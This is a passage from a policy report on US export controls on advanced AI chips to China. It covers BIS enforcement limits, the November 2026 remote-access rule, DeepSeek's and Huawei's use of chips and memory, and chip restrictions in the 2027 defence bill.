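In the mid-2020s BIS had about a dozen export control officers stationed abroad. With help from other American officials, they completed roughly 1,500 end-use checks in 2023, then a record. The checks covered every kind of controlled product, from aircraft parts to laboratory equipment, and only a small share concerned AI chips. A single officer in Singapore was responsible for South-East Asia, Australia and New Zealand, a region where Megaspeed alone was importing billions of dollars' worth of chips.

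Under a 2004 arrangement, China's commerce ministry sets up each BIS visit in the country and sends officials along. This is an improvement on the late 1990s, when inspectors saw one Chinese computer out of 191. BIS's threat in October 2022 to list companies whose governments would not cooperate also seems to have had some effect. In August 2023, after completing visits to 27 Chinese companies, BIS took them off its Unverified List, which names buyers it has been unable to check. But the Chinese government still has notice of every visit and decides whether it happens.

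More inspectors would help most in third countries that are willing to admit them. An officer can count the racks in a Malaysian data centre, compare serial numbers with the seller's records and return a month later. The replica servers in the New York case suggest that officers would have to switch some machines on, not just count them from the aisle. Congress is considering chips that report their own location, partly to reduce the need for such visits. But inspectors can't tell from a location signal or a serial number who is logged in from another country.

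### Why renting was outside the rules

Export controls were developed for goods that cross borders, but a company can rent a chip and use it remotely without moving it. In 2009 BIS issued an opinion that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Malaysian data centre could therefore let a Chinese company use thousands of H100s that no one could have sold to that company without a licence.

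This gap was serious under the total-capacity argument, because a company that rents 10,000 chips for a year can train the same model as one that owns 10,000, and can download the finished weights. The H200 conditions of January 2026 restricted remote users, but only for chips sold under that policy.

### The limit on remote access

On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). As an interim final rule, it took effect before the public could comment, on 19 November. BIS said in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the National Security Council and the Treasury had ordered and drafted the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*,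 that this had never happened before with a BIS rule.

A seller now needs a licence for an advanced AI chip, or a computer containing one, if the seller knows the product will go into a data centre that provides computing power, directly or indirectly, to companies headquartered in Macau or an embargoed country, or to their subsidiaries. The requirement applies only if the computing power provided to them exceeds 12 million TPP. BIS decides applications case by case.

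The limit is a sum over chips, so it converts into different numbers for different models:

| Chip | TPP | Approximate number within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 4,992 | 2,400 |
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,800 | 760 |
| Nvidia B300 | 56,000 | 214 |

A customer can do serious work with 760 H100s. DeepSeek reported that the main training run for its V3 model of December 2024 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have about the same computing power as H100s. On 760 chips that would take about five months:

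2,800,000 ÷ 760 ≈ 3,700 hours ≈ 153 days

The largest models of 2026 need far more computing power than V3 did, so the limit keeps a Chinese laboratory from training one of them on a single unlicensed cluster. The laboratory could still use such a cluster to train smaller models or to run finished ones for many customers.

BIS tried to prevent data centres from dividing a large cluster into pieces to avoid the limit. Morrison Foerster explains that the limit applies across "linked data centers", which are sites networked to share work as a unified whole. A Chinese company could apparently still rent just under 12 million TPP from each of several unconnected operators. These separate clusters are a poor substitute for a single large one in training, but they work well for inference, since each site can answer its own users.

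The control also applies after the sale. If a data centre in Thailand buys chips for local banks and two years later rents them to a Chinese company above the limit, the operator needs a licence, even if it had no part in the original purchase. Earlier controls depended mostly on what the seller knew on the day of shipment. Putting the duty on the operator is sensible because it is best placed to know who its customers are, but its income also depends on those customers.

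BIS describes the rule as applying to overseas data centres. Chips that have never left the United States are not exports, so a Chinese company's American subsidiary that rents computing power in Virginia seems to fall outside the rule. EconoTimes reports that a group of senators had asked the Commerce Department four days earlier to deal with gaps involving such subsidiaries.

### The exemption for recommender systems

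The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, the software that decides which products an online shop displays or which video a user sees next. BIS reasons that these "do not pose the same national security threat". The exemption matters a lot to companies like ByteDance, whose main business depends on recommendations, and it lets data centres keep a large amount of harmless trade.

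It is also an end-use assurance of the kind that the October 2022 threshold was meant to make unnecessary. A customer can quickly switch the same chips from ranking videos to training a language model. EconoTimes reports that operators must meet reporting and due-diligence conditions to use the exemption. An operator has a better chance of noticing a switch than an official in Washington does, because training keeps thousands of chips busy together for weeks, while the load of a recommender system rises and falls with user activity. But some recommender systems are now large models that need long training runs themselves, so the pattern of use may not show whether a customer has switched.

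### Five more countries

The second part of the rule requires a licence to ship advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore or Brazil, whoever the buyer is. BIS says these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand also appear in the American prosecutions as transit points. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the State Department or the national security adviser.

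Buyers with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt, provided that the exporter files reports, which Stan describes as monthly. Microsoft can therefore keep filling a data centre in Johor without a licence for each shipment, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply. The exemption favours American companies commercially, but it also has a security reason, since American authorities can subpoena an American company's records and prosecute its executives. The remote-access limit still applies to exempt companies, so Microsoft needs a licence to rent Alibaba large amounts of computing power from new chips in Johor.

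A destination rule has the same advantages here as it had for China in 2022. An exporter can tell that it needs a licence without working out who owns Swiftdata, and officials can examine the buyer before the chips leave. It also has the same drawbacks. A Brazilian university must now apply for chips that a Portuguese one can buy without a licence, and BIS, whose enforcement staff were already overstretched in July, has more applications to review. Smugglers can also move to a sixth country. BIS has warned that it may impose import restrictions or tighter licensing on countries that tolerate evasion.

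China's government called the rule "economic coercion". At a briefing on 20 November, Trump went further than his own officials and said the United States was keeping data centres from moving abroad because China would "take all of them". He gave no details and said he had not briefed his officials. The rule does not forbid foreign data centres, and four months earlier the United States had made it easier for some data centres in the UAE to obtain chips.

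### Due diligence and the 90-day deadline

The new rule requires data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in China or another country of concern. This requirement resembles the suspended Affiliates Rule. It matters most for customers like Megaspeed, whose owner on paper, Swiftdata, is a recently created company with one director. A diligent seller would at least have asked who was behind Swiftdata, though it might well have received a plausible answer.

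For chip factories, the rule tightens the January 2025 presumption that an advanced chip belongs in the upper tier. A designer based in a country that now faces a licence requirement, or whose owner is based in one, has fewer ways to show that its chip is less powerful. This is meant to stop a Chinese company from using a design firm in, for example, Singapore to have its own AI chips made abroad.

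Data centres that already provided more than 12 million TPP to companies from countries of concern have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". The threat works on an operator that plans to expand or will need replacement parts, but less well on one that already has all the chips it wants and could keep renting them out for years.

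The legal status of those earlier rentals is disputed. Morrison Foerster write that BIS makes "significant but contestable assertions" about data centres that served Chinese customers before the rule. An operator that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions has good reason to object if officials now treat its contracts as suspect. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster expect the limit and how linked sites are added up to be among the main subjects.

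### Two readings of the smuggling record

Supporters of the ban take the smuggling cases as proof that officials should not trust declarations. In every prosecution, a seller or a shipping document named a false recipient, and the lie usually went undetected for months. If officials had accepted assurances of civilian use from buyers in China, a smuggler willing to invent an estate agency in Florida could have bought the chips directly by claiming to represent a hospital in Shanghai.

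Critics say the ban leaks badly. If smugglers have moved anything like a million chips, the controls have denied China much less than their design suggests, while honest buyers have gone without and Nvidia has lost the legal trade. A performance threshold is also supposed to free officials from judging buyers, but it doesn't do so outside China. An exporter shipping to Malaysia has to know who will really receive the chips. The headquarters requirement, the Entity List and the remote-access limit all depend on the same kind of information, which can take a long time to establish, as the Megaspeed case shows.

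Both readings are partly right. Under a performance threshold, enforcers have to establish who has the chips and where, but not what they are for. That is easier, at least in countries that admit inspectors, but still too much for one officer in Singapore. A government that announces a ban without paying for enforcement should expect results like these.

A leaky ban can still slow its target. Smugglers charge for their risk, and their customers don't get Nvidia's support. The threefold rise in the unofficial price of H200 servers suggests that smugglers aren't meeting demand, although Beijing's own limits on licensed H200s probably account for part of it.

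Legal sales would reduce smuggling only of the models that can be sold legally. A buyer who can get a licensed H200 at close to the normal price has little reason to pay a smuggler for one, but still has a strong reason to buy a smuggled B300. To remove the incentive altogether, the United States would have to sell China its best chips, which would end the control.

### Renting instead of selling

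Some researchers have proposed treating remote access as a safer substitute for sales. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim set out the reasoning in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). They wanted cloud companies to identify their largest customers, as banks do, and to report those that could be training dangerous models. They argued that controlling digital access is more precise than limiting chip sales, because a government can set how much computing power a customer gets and suspend access at any time.

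In the licensing model from earlier, renting lowers both the chance of undetected misuse and the harm. The operator knows how many chips a customer is using, for how long and in what pattern, so a customer who said it was running a shopping site and then occupies 5,000 chips for six weeks will stand out. The operator can then stop the harm from growing by cutting off access. If a chip has a useful life of five years and the operator discovers the misuse and cuts the customer off after three months, the customer has had 5 per cent of the computing power it would have had by owning the chip. After a sale to China, the exporting state would probably not discover the misuse, and could not take the chip back if it did.

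Renting out chips instead of selling them addresses much less of the concern for someone who accepts the total-capacity argument. An honest customer that trains a better commercial model on rented chips improves China's AI about as much as one that trains it on chips it owns. It can download the model's weights before the contract ends, and after that no one can cut off its access to them. The remaining difference is that the chips stay outside China, so China doesn't build up a stock of hardware and the United States can decide each year whether to keep allowing the rentals.

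Monitoring also has limits. An operator can see that a customer is training a large model, but not whether the model is for translation or missile guidance. To find out, it would have to read the customer's code and data, which few companies would accept from a foreign supplier. A Chinese company might also rent through an intermediary in another country, much as smugglers buy through one. And the operator has to be willing and able to monitor its customers. Megaspeed calls itself an Nvidia Cloud Partner on its website, and if the suspicions about it are right, a policy of renting through companies like it would have relied on a smuggler to do the monitoring.

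The proposal is therefore strongest for large American cloud companies, which have other customers to lose and are subject to American courts. They would also earn the revenue that Nvidia loses from a ban on sales. Beijing may object, since it has already rationed H200s, and renting chips that Washington can switch off would make China more dependent than buying H200s does. Chinese companies with military or other sensitive work would have strong reason not to rent. Under the diversion argument that favours renting, though those companies would then turn to smuggled or Chinese chips.

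The November rule already partly does this. BIS reviews large rentals to a Chinese company case by case, while a direct sale of B300s to that company's subsidiary in Malaysia faces a presumption of denial. BIS could use the rental licences to require usage records, regular audits and a right to suspend service. For the H200, it required only a description of how the buyer screens its customers. If it does the same for data centres abroad, renting will lose its main advantage in practice.

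## Chinese AI and chipmaking under the restrictions

Four years after the first rule, Chinese developers release models that trail the best American ones by well under a year. Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers have taken over most of Nvidia's legal business in China, yet Huawei produces less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia. Both supporters and opponents of selling American chips to China cite these facts, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the restrictions.

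### What DeepSeek trained its models on

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, is the example both sides cite most. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips that Nvidia could sell freely in China until October 2023. Training took 2.788 million chip-hours, which would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

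This figure leaves out earlier experiments and staff, though many people took it for the whole cost of the model. High-Flyer had also built a cluster of about 10,000 A100s before the controls began. V3 is poor evidence of what a developer can do without American chips, because DeepSeek had thousands of them, some from before the ban and some that the 2022 rule failed to cover.

DeepSeek's V3 was still efficient to train. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares it with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 11 times as many GPU-hours (30.84 million, on H100s) and performed comparably or worse. Much of the saving came from a design called mixture of experts, which uses only part of the model for each word. V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters at a time, while Llama uses all 405 billion.

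Accounts of the hardware behind V4, which DeepSeek released in April 2026, conflict. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) relays a report that DeepSeek was developing a new model on smuggled Blackwells, the generation of Nvidia chips that includes the B300. Unnamed sources said that smugglers had installed the chips in data centres where the sale was legal, waited for an inspection, then dismantled them and shipped them to China. In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official said that DeepSeek had trained its coming model on Blackwells, and expected the company to remove the technical traces of their use. Arab News reported that the official would not say how the government knew.

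When DeepSeek released V4, Fortune (2026) reported that the company said it had used Huawei's Ascend processors. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes testing one technique on both Nvidia and Ascend chips, which is consistent with DeepSeek having used either kind. It could also have used both, since a developer can use different chips for different stages. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes post-training V4 models, the refinement that follows the main training run, on a Huawei cluster. But the research institute Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek had earlier tried to train a model called R2 on Ascend chips, could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia.

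### Where developers run short

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". An executive who wants the ban lifted has reason to say this, but DeepSeek has also blamed a lack of computing power for specific weaknesses in its products. In its December 2025 report on V3.2, the company attributed the model's narrower general knowledge to less training.

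The final training run may be the smallest part of the difficulty. The arithmetic in such a run grows roughly with the number of parameters in use multiplied by the amount of text. V4's larger version uses 49 billion parameters at a time and trained on 33 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with V3's 37 billion and 14.8 trillion:

(49 × 33) ÷ (37 × 14.8) ≈ 3

If V4 used chips as efficiently as V3 did, its main run would have taken about 8 million H800-hours. The 2,048 chips that DeepSeek disclosed in 2024 could have done that in a little over five months.

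Running experiments and serving customers take many more chips than final training runs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) finds that the Chinese start-ups MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs. Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers took up most of his team's resources, while OpenAI could devote a great deal to research. Chow and Chen report in *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China’s AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model* that DeepSeek warned at V4's launch that it could serve the model only at limited capacity until Huawei's new systems "ship at scale" in the second half of the year.

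### How far behind Chinese AI is

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, a leading American laboratory, spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese start-ups MiniMax and Zhipu combined. The gap between the two countries' best-equipped companies is probably smaller, because ByteDance and Alibaba have far more chips than either start-up. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that the overall gap had not changed much by April 2026, but sees reasons it could grow as American companies build data centres with millions of chips. Zhipu's chief executive, Tang Jie, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

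The gap in capability between Chinese and American models is easier to measure, but its size depends on the test. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months.

CAISI (2026), the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, put V4 about eight months behind. DeepSeek estimated its own lag in reasoning at three to six months. The estimates differ largely because they rely on different tests. On a well-known set of science questions, V4 scored 90 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96, but on a private software test that CAISI had built, they scored 44 and 78. Developers can tune a model to public tests, even without meaning to, so private tests are probably a better guide to ability. CAISI belongs to the same department as BIS, but it chose its tests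 before seeing the results.

CAISI also reports the gap as a difference in scores, on a scale where each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 12 times better, and it would solve about 93 per cent of the tasks that V4 has an even chance of solving. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, as summarised by Caixin Global (2026), puts the gap between the two countries' best models at 2.7 per cent, but a small percentage gap on a general score can hide a large difference on hard tasks.

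Newer Chinese models may have narrowed the lag. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best models with published weights, many of which are Chinese, have trailed closed models by an average of four months. In July the Chinese start-up Moonshot announced Kimi K3. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 benchmarks and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot selected and published those results itself, as DeepSeek did with V4's.

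### Why fewer chips have not meant a longer lag

If Chinese laboratories have perhaps a tenth of the computing power, a lag of seven or eight months looks surprisingly short. Better algorithms are part of the reason. When working with a million tokens of text, DeepSeek's V4 needs only 27 per cent as much arithmetic per token as V3.2, and a tenth as much stored data.

DeepSeek has also reduced its dependence on fast links between chips. It calculates that a chip that exchanges results with other chips while it computes needs only one gigabyte per second of link speed for every 6.1 trillion operations per second. An Ascend 950, rated at 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, would need about 163 gigabytes per second, and Huawei's links are rated at about six times that speed. A control on link speed, like the one in the 2022 rule, would do little to hinder a model designed this way.

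Better algorithms do not replace chips, because DeepSeek publishes its methods and an American laboratory that adopts them still has ten times the computing power. Ideas also spread from American laboratories, and several others built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, sometimes with much less computing power, because they knew it could be done.

Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, more clearly helps the follower. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. Deccan Herald reported that the official who spoke about the Blackwells said V4 probably relied on distillation too. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude. Distilling DeepSeek's R1 model into smaller ones can take as few as 4 billion tokens.

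Distilling R1 into a smaller model preserved nearly all of its mathematics performance but much less of its science performance. R1 scored 97 per cent on a mathematics test and 72 per cent on science questions, while a distilled model with 7 billion parameters scored 93 and 49. Epoch AI concludes that distillation could cut the computing power a follower needs several-fold, though probably not tenfold. If that is right, China's short lag is partly due to American models. Chip sales policy would not change this directly, but tighter control over who can use the models might.

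Smuggling and rental also complicate the comparison, because nobody outside these companies knows how many chips they use. If DeepSeek did train V4 on smuggled Blackwells, V4 is evidence of poor enforcement. It would not show that Chinese developers can manage without the best American chips, and might even suggest that they can't.

### Huawei's Ascend chips

Huawei has sold AI processors under the Ascend name since 2018. The table compares recent models with Nvidia's by TPP, the performance measure in the American rules. The Ascend figures come from Epoch AI's specifications and production estimates.

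| Chip | Approximate TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,400 | 4,000 |
| Ascend 950PR (2026) | 8,000 | 1,600 |
| Ascend 950DT (2026) | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| Ascend 910C (2025) | 12,500 | 3,200 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 |
| Nvidia B300 | 56,000 | 8,000 |

By this measure the new Ascends are weaker than the 910C, although they handle shorter number formats that the 910C does not. Manufacturing probably explains the weaker performance. Many 910Cs contain TSMC silicon that Huawei obtained in 2024 through another company, Sophgo, despite the controls. The Decoder cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei stockpiled more than 2.9 million such dies. For the 950, Huawei has to rely much more on SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker.

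Export controls keep the most advanced machines for printing circuits out of China, so SMIC fits about half as many transistors into the same area as TSMC does. Its process also leaves more defects, and a larger die is more likely to contain one. Epoch AI illustrates this with a phone chip of 137 square millimetres, of which it assumes 70 per cent work. For other sizes at the same defect rate:

share that work = 0.70^(area ÷ 137)

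This gives about 18 per cent for a 910C die of 665 square millimetres and 35 per cent for a 950 die of 400. Huawei can still use some faulty dies by switching off the damaged part, but the lower figure for large dies helps explain why it chose smaller ones. Tom's Hardware cites estimates that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend, compared with about three at TSMC for similar chips.

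Huawei shipped about 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and 800,000 in 2025. Epoch AI expects about 1.5 million in 2026, equal in computing power to 880,000 H100s, and expects Nvidia to produce the equivalent of 23 million H100s. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* (2025) describes an earlier plan for up to 1.6 million dies, enough for only about 800,000 Ascends, since each contains two dies.

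### Memory as the bottleneck

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) now limits Huawei more than the processors do. SemiAnalysis forecast in 2025 that SMIC would have enough capacity by the end of that year. China's HBM output was still tiny, and Chinese firms were living on about 13 million stacks that they had bought before the American controls on HBM took effect. Epoch AI's breakdown of Huawei's 2026 production shows how much depends on the source of the memory:

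| Chip | Estimated units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower ordinary memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Its figure for Chinese HBM may be too high, because no Chinese company was making HBM in volume as late as 25 November, according to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026). Huawei has reportedly told some customers to find their own memory (Stan, 2026, *HBM smuggling*).

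Epoch AI calculates that with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would make only about 1 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2028. A very optimistic expansion would bring it to the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, less than Nvidia's output in 2026. Forecasts that far ahead are uncertain. At an event in September, Huawei brought the training version of its next chip forward by three quarters, to early 2027. *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), published by Chinese state media, presents this as part of a broad advance. But *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei admitted at the same event that supply could not keep up.

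### Nvidia's share of the Chinese market

Jensen Huang said in May 2025 that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market had fallen from 95 per cent to 50 per cent in about four years, and he has since put it at zero. Huang has a commercial interest in the political argument over chip sales, and no independent data series covers the whole period. The zero figure leaves out smuggled chips, and it soon became slightly inaccurate when Nvidia delivered some licensed H200s in the second half of 2026. Huawei expects about $12 billion of revenue from AI chips this year.

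The Chinese government also contributed to the fall by discouraging purchases of the H20 and restricting imports of the H200 when American officials were willing to allow both.

### The argument for selling

Huang has called the export controls a failure, and David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, argued in 2025 that the United States should not hand Huawei the entire Chinese market. Their arguments are more persuasive about what could happen in the 2030s than about the situation in 2026.

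When Nvidia is barred from selling to Alibaba and Tencent, those companies have to make Chinese chips work. Their spending funds Huawei's next design and gives its suppliers a reason to build factories. Nvidia loses that revenue, some of which would have paid for research. Its sales in China were $17 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2025, or 13 per cent of its revenue, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, expected the market to grow to about $50 billion a year.

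Nvidia's loss of developers may matter more than its loss of revenue. Most AI programmers write for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, and a company that has built everything on CUDA can't easily change chips. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is much less mature. But Nvidia improved CUDA partly by working with demanding customers who found its faults, and the ban pushes similar customers to Huawei. DeepSeek reportedly gave Huawei access to V4 several weeks before its release, when Nvidia did not yet have a copy, and Huawei's new chips could run the model on the first day. Huawei's 950 chip also has hardware that supports CUDA's style of programming, which should make it easier for developers to switch.

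Once the software is good enough for DeepSeek, Huawei can sell it elsewhere. The company is already looking at markets such as Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). The United States would then have given up both the sales and the influence that comes from supplying something other countries need, for a few years' delay.

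### The reply

Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before October 2022. It set up a national chip fund in 2014, and its Made in China 2025 plan, released in 2015, aimed to replace imports. Its response to the H200 suggests that renewed American sales would not change this aim. Even Sacks said in December 2025 that China was turning the chips away because it wanted semiconductor independence.

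This reply explains the government's behaviour better than the companies'. Before the ban, Chinese internet companies mostly bought Nvidia's chips, whatever Beijing planned, because they were better. The restrictions gave those companies a commercial reason to do what the government already wanted. Earlier American measures had a similar effect on Huawei, which lost access to TSMC in 2020.

Defenders of the ban have stronger evidence that supply, rather than demand, limits Huawei's sales. In September 2026, China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) reported that Huawei was asking more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for a 950DT card, 20 to 50 per cent more than two months before. Cambricon, its Beijing rival, had raised the price of its next chip by 20 to 30 per cent. AsiaAI.FYI's *DeepSeek's Huawei Order* (2026) mentions an order by DeepSeek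 for 160,000 950DTs, which would be half of Epoch AI's estimate for the whole year. The order is uncertain because the reported price of $16,000 per card is less than half what Huawei was asking.

If Huawei can sell every chip it makes, an H200 sold to Tencent adds to China's total computing power this year rather than replacing a Huawei sale. The nearly 880,000 chips that BIS had approved by May 2026 had at least as much computing power as Epoch AI expects from all of Huawei's production for the year. Competition from Nvidia could still lower Huawei's prices, and over several years it might discourage investment in new factories. But more orders would not enable Chinese factories to make the memory they don't yet know how to produce in volume.

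The claim about lost research is weak so far. Nvidia's revenue rose from $27 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2023 to $130 billion two years later, and its research spending rose from about $7 billion to $13 billion. When other buyers were taking everything Nvidia could produce, refusing a Chinese order mostly changed who got the chips. The H20 was an exception, because Nvidia had made it for the Chinese market and then lost that market. The claim would be much stronger if demand elsewhere fell.

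The evidence on developers is mixed. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026), a field study of Ascend chips, found that only some features of a widely used program for serving models were available on Huawei's platform, and that the available features varied between versions. Epoch AI observes that Chinese laboratories still choose Nvidia when they can. Smuggled and rented chips also run CUDA, so a leaky ban keeps some Chinese developers on Nvidia's software.

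### Why the effect of the ban is hard to isolate

The controls began less than two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so there is hardly any earlier period of competition in language models to compare with. Epoch AI's series begins in 2023, and China's lag has averaged seven months since then. The controls may have stopped China from catching up, or they may have had no effect and followers in this field usually trail by about seven months.

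The effects also came late. Chinese companies trained their models of 2023 to 2025 partly on A100s bought before the ban, H800s that fell outside the first rule and H20s that fell outside the second. Huawei was using up stockpiled TSMC silicon and Korean memory. As these stocks run out, 2026 and 2027 should be better years for judging the policy, although licensed H200s and the new limits on renting chips abroad will also make its effects harder to isolate.

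Several policies also operate at once, and people often credit one with the effects of another. Huawei's shortage of HBM and SMIC's lack of the most advanced lithography machines result from the controls on memory and equipment, so they do not show that refusing to sell finished chips works. The policies do depend on each other, because without the equipment controls Huawei could have replaced Nvidia as a supplier much sooner, and the chip ban would have achieved little besides giving Huawei the market.

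### Findings that would favour selling or denying

In the licensing model from earlier, the harm from an honest sale depends on what the buyer could get instead. Most of the dispute over Huawei is about that quantity, now and in a few years. Some future findings would help settle it:

| Question | Finding that favours selling | Finding that favours denying |
|---|---|---|
| Does Huawei lack customers or supply? | It has unsold chips or cuts its prices | Its customers wait and its prices rise |
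| Do Nvidia's sales slow Chinese investment? | Chinese firms cancel factories when American chips arrive | They keep building regardless |
| What do developers do with more chips? | Their models improve little | They catch up in capability or serve many more users |
| Which software do developers use? | Developers outside China move to Huawei's platform | Chinese developers stay with CUDA despite the ban |

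The evidence from 2026 on supply clearly favours denying China the chips. The evidence on investment points the same way, since Beijing restricted the H200 to protect its own industry, but the restriction also implies that Beijing feared imports would have some effect. Chinese executives' comments about shortages suggest that more chips would help their companies, though nobody has measured by how much. The few large companies that received about 10,000 H200s each might have provided a test, but they had the chips for only a few months before Nvidia stopped selling them.

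These findings matter mainly to someone who accepts the total-capacity argument, since a weapons laboratory that needs 16 chips can get them whether Huawei makes one million a year or ten million. For total capacity, the most useful figure to watch is probably China's HBM output. If it grows as fast as Epoch AI's optimistic case assumes, refusing to sell a Chinese buyer an H200 in 2030 will deprive that buyer of very little, and the cost to Nvidia will be harder to justify.

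## The 2027 defence bill: a ban in law and chips that report their location

Since October 2022 the executive branch has set the main American limits on AI chip sales to China, and it can change them without Congress's approval. By 9 December 2026 Congress was close to passing its own limit in the annual defence bill, which would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and require companies to track the chips they export.

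### Three acts in one bill

Congress has passed a National Defense Authorization Act every year for more than half a century, so members like to attach other bills to it. Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026) reports that the 2027 version takes language from three export-control bills. Two of these are the AI Overwatch Act, which contains the Blackwell ban and gives Congress a role in licensing, and the Chip Security Act, which deals with tracking.

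The Match Act would push American allies to sell China fewer of the machines that make chips. Chris McGuire, the former official who criticised the H200 approvals, said that negotiators had softened it, but that it would still ban the use of American technology in several critical tools China can now buy (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). If the act works, it will prolong China's shortages of chips and memory, and the case for denying China finished chips depends largely on those shortages.

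The House passed its defence bill on 22 July. By then, senators had put the three acts into a planned package of amendments to their own version. Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, gave it on 3 December, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) published the negotiated text five days later, and the House could vote on it that week. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the two chambers had released versions that still differed. Both chambers have to pass the same text, and the president has to sign it.

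A similar attempt failed a year earlier. The GAIN AI Act (Congressional Record, 2025) would have made it American policy to deny licences for any AI chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. It passed the Senate as part of the 2026 defence bill, but negotiators left it out of the final version. This time negotiators kept the chip measures, partly because of the Megaspeed scandal and anger over the H200 approvals.

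### Performance limits in the Overwatch drafts

Two drafts from earlier in 2026 set out the Overwatch limits in detail. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) in April with Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and four other senators. Representative Brian Mast offered the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) in June. The drafts use the same figures, but negotiators later changed other parts of the package, and the final figures may differ.

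Both drafts sort data-centre chips into two classes. A "covered" chip needs a licence, and officials must tell Congress before granting one. Officials must refuse every licence application for a "restricted" chip.

The covered class includes everything in 3A090 that the maker designed or marketed for data centres, except CPUs. It also includes any data-centre chip with a memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 gigabytes per second, a bandwidth to other chips of at least 1,100, or a combined total of at least 1,700. The Financial Times reported that Intel gave its Chinese customers the same three figures in April 2025, when the government was restricting the H20 through private instructions. The drafts would therefore put into public law a limit on memory bandwidth, which the published licence test has never had.

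A chip is restricted if its TPP is at least 21,000, the ceiling BIS set in January 2026 for case-by-case review, or if it has a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 21. The limits are lower for chips that first went on the market after 1 January 2026. These are restricted if they have a TPP of at least 4,800 or meet one of two density tests that apply from lower TPPs.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | Treatment in the drafts |
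|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia RTX 4090 (gaming) | 5,300 | 1,000 | Outside both classes |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Licence possible, after notice to Congress |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Licence possible, after notice to Congress |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Licence possible, after notice to Congress |
| A new chip equal to the H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Refusal |
| Nvidia B300 | 56,000 | 8,000 | Refusal |

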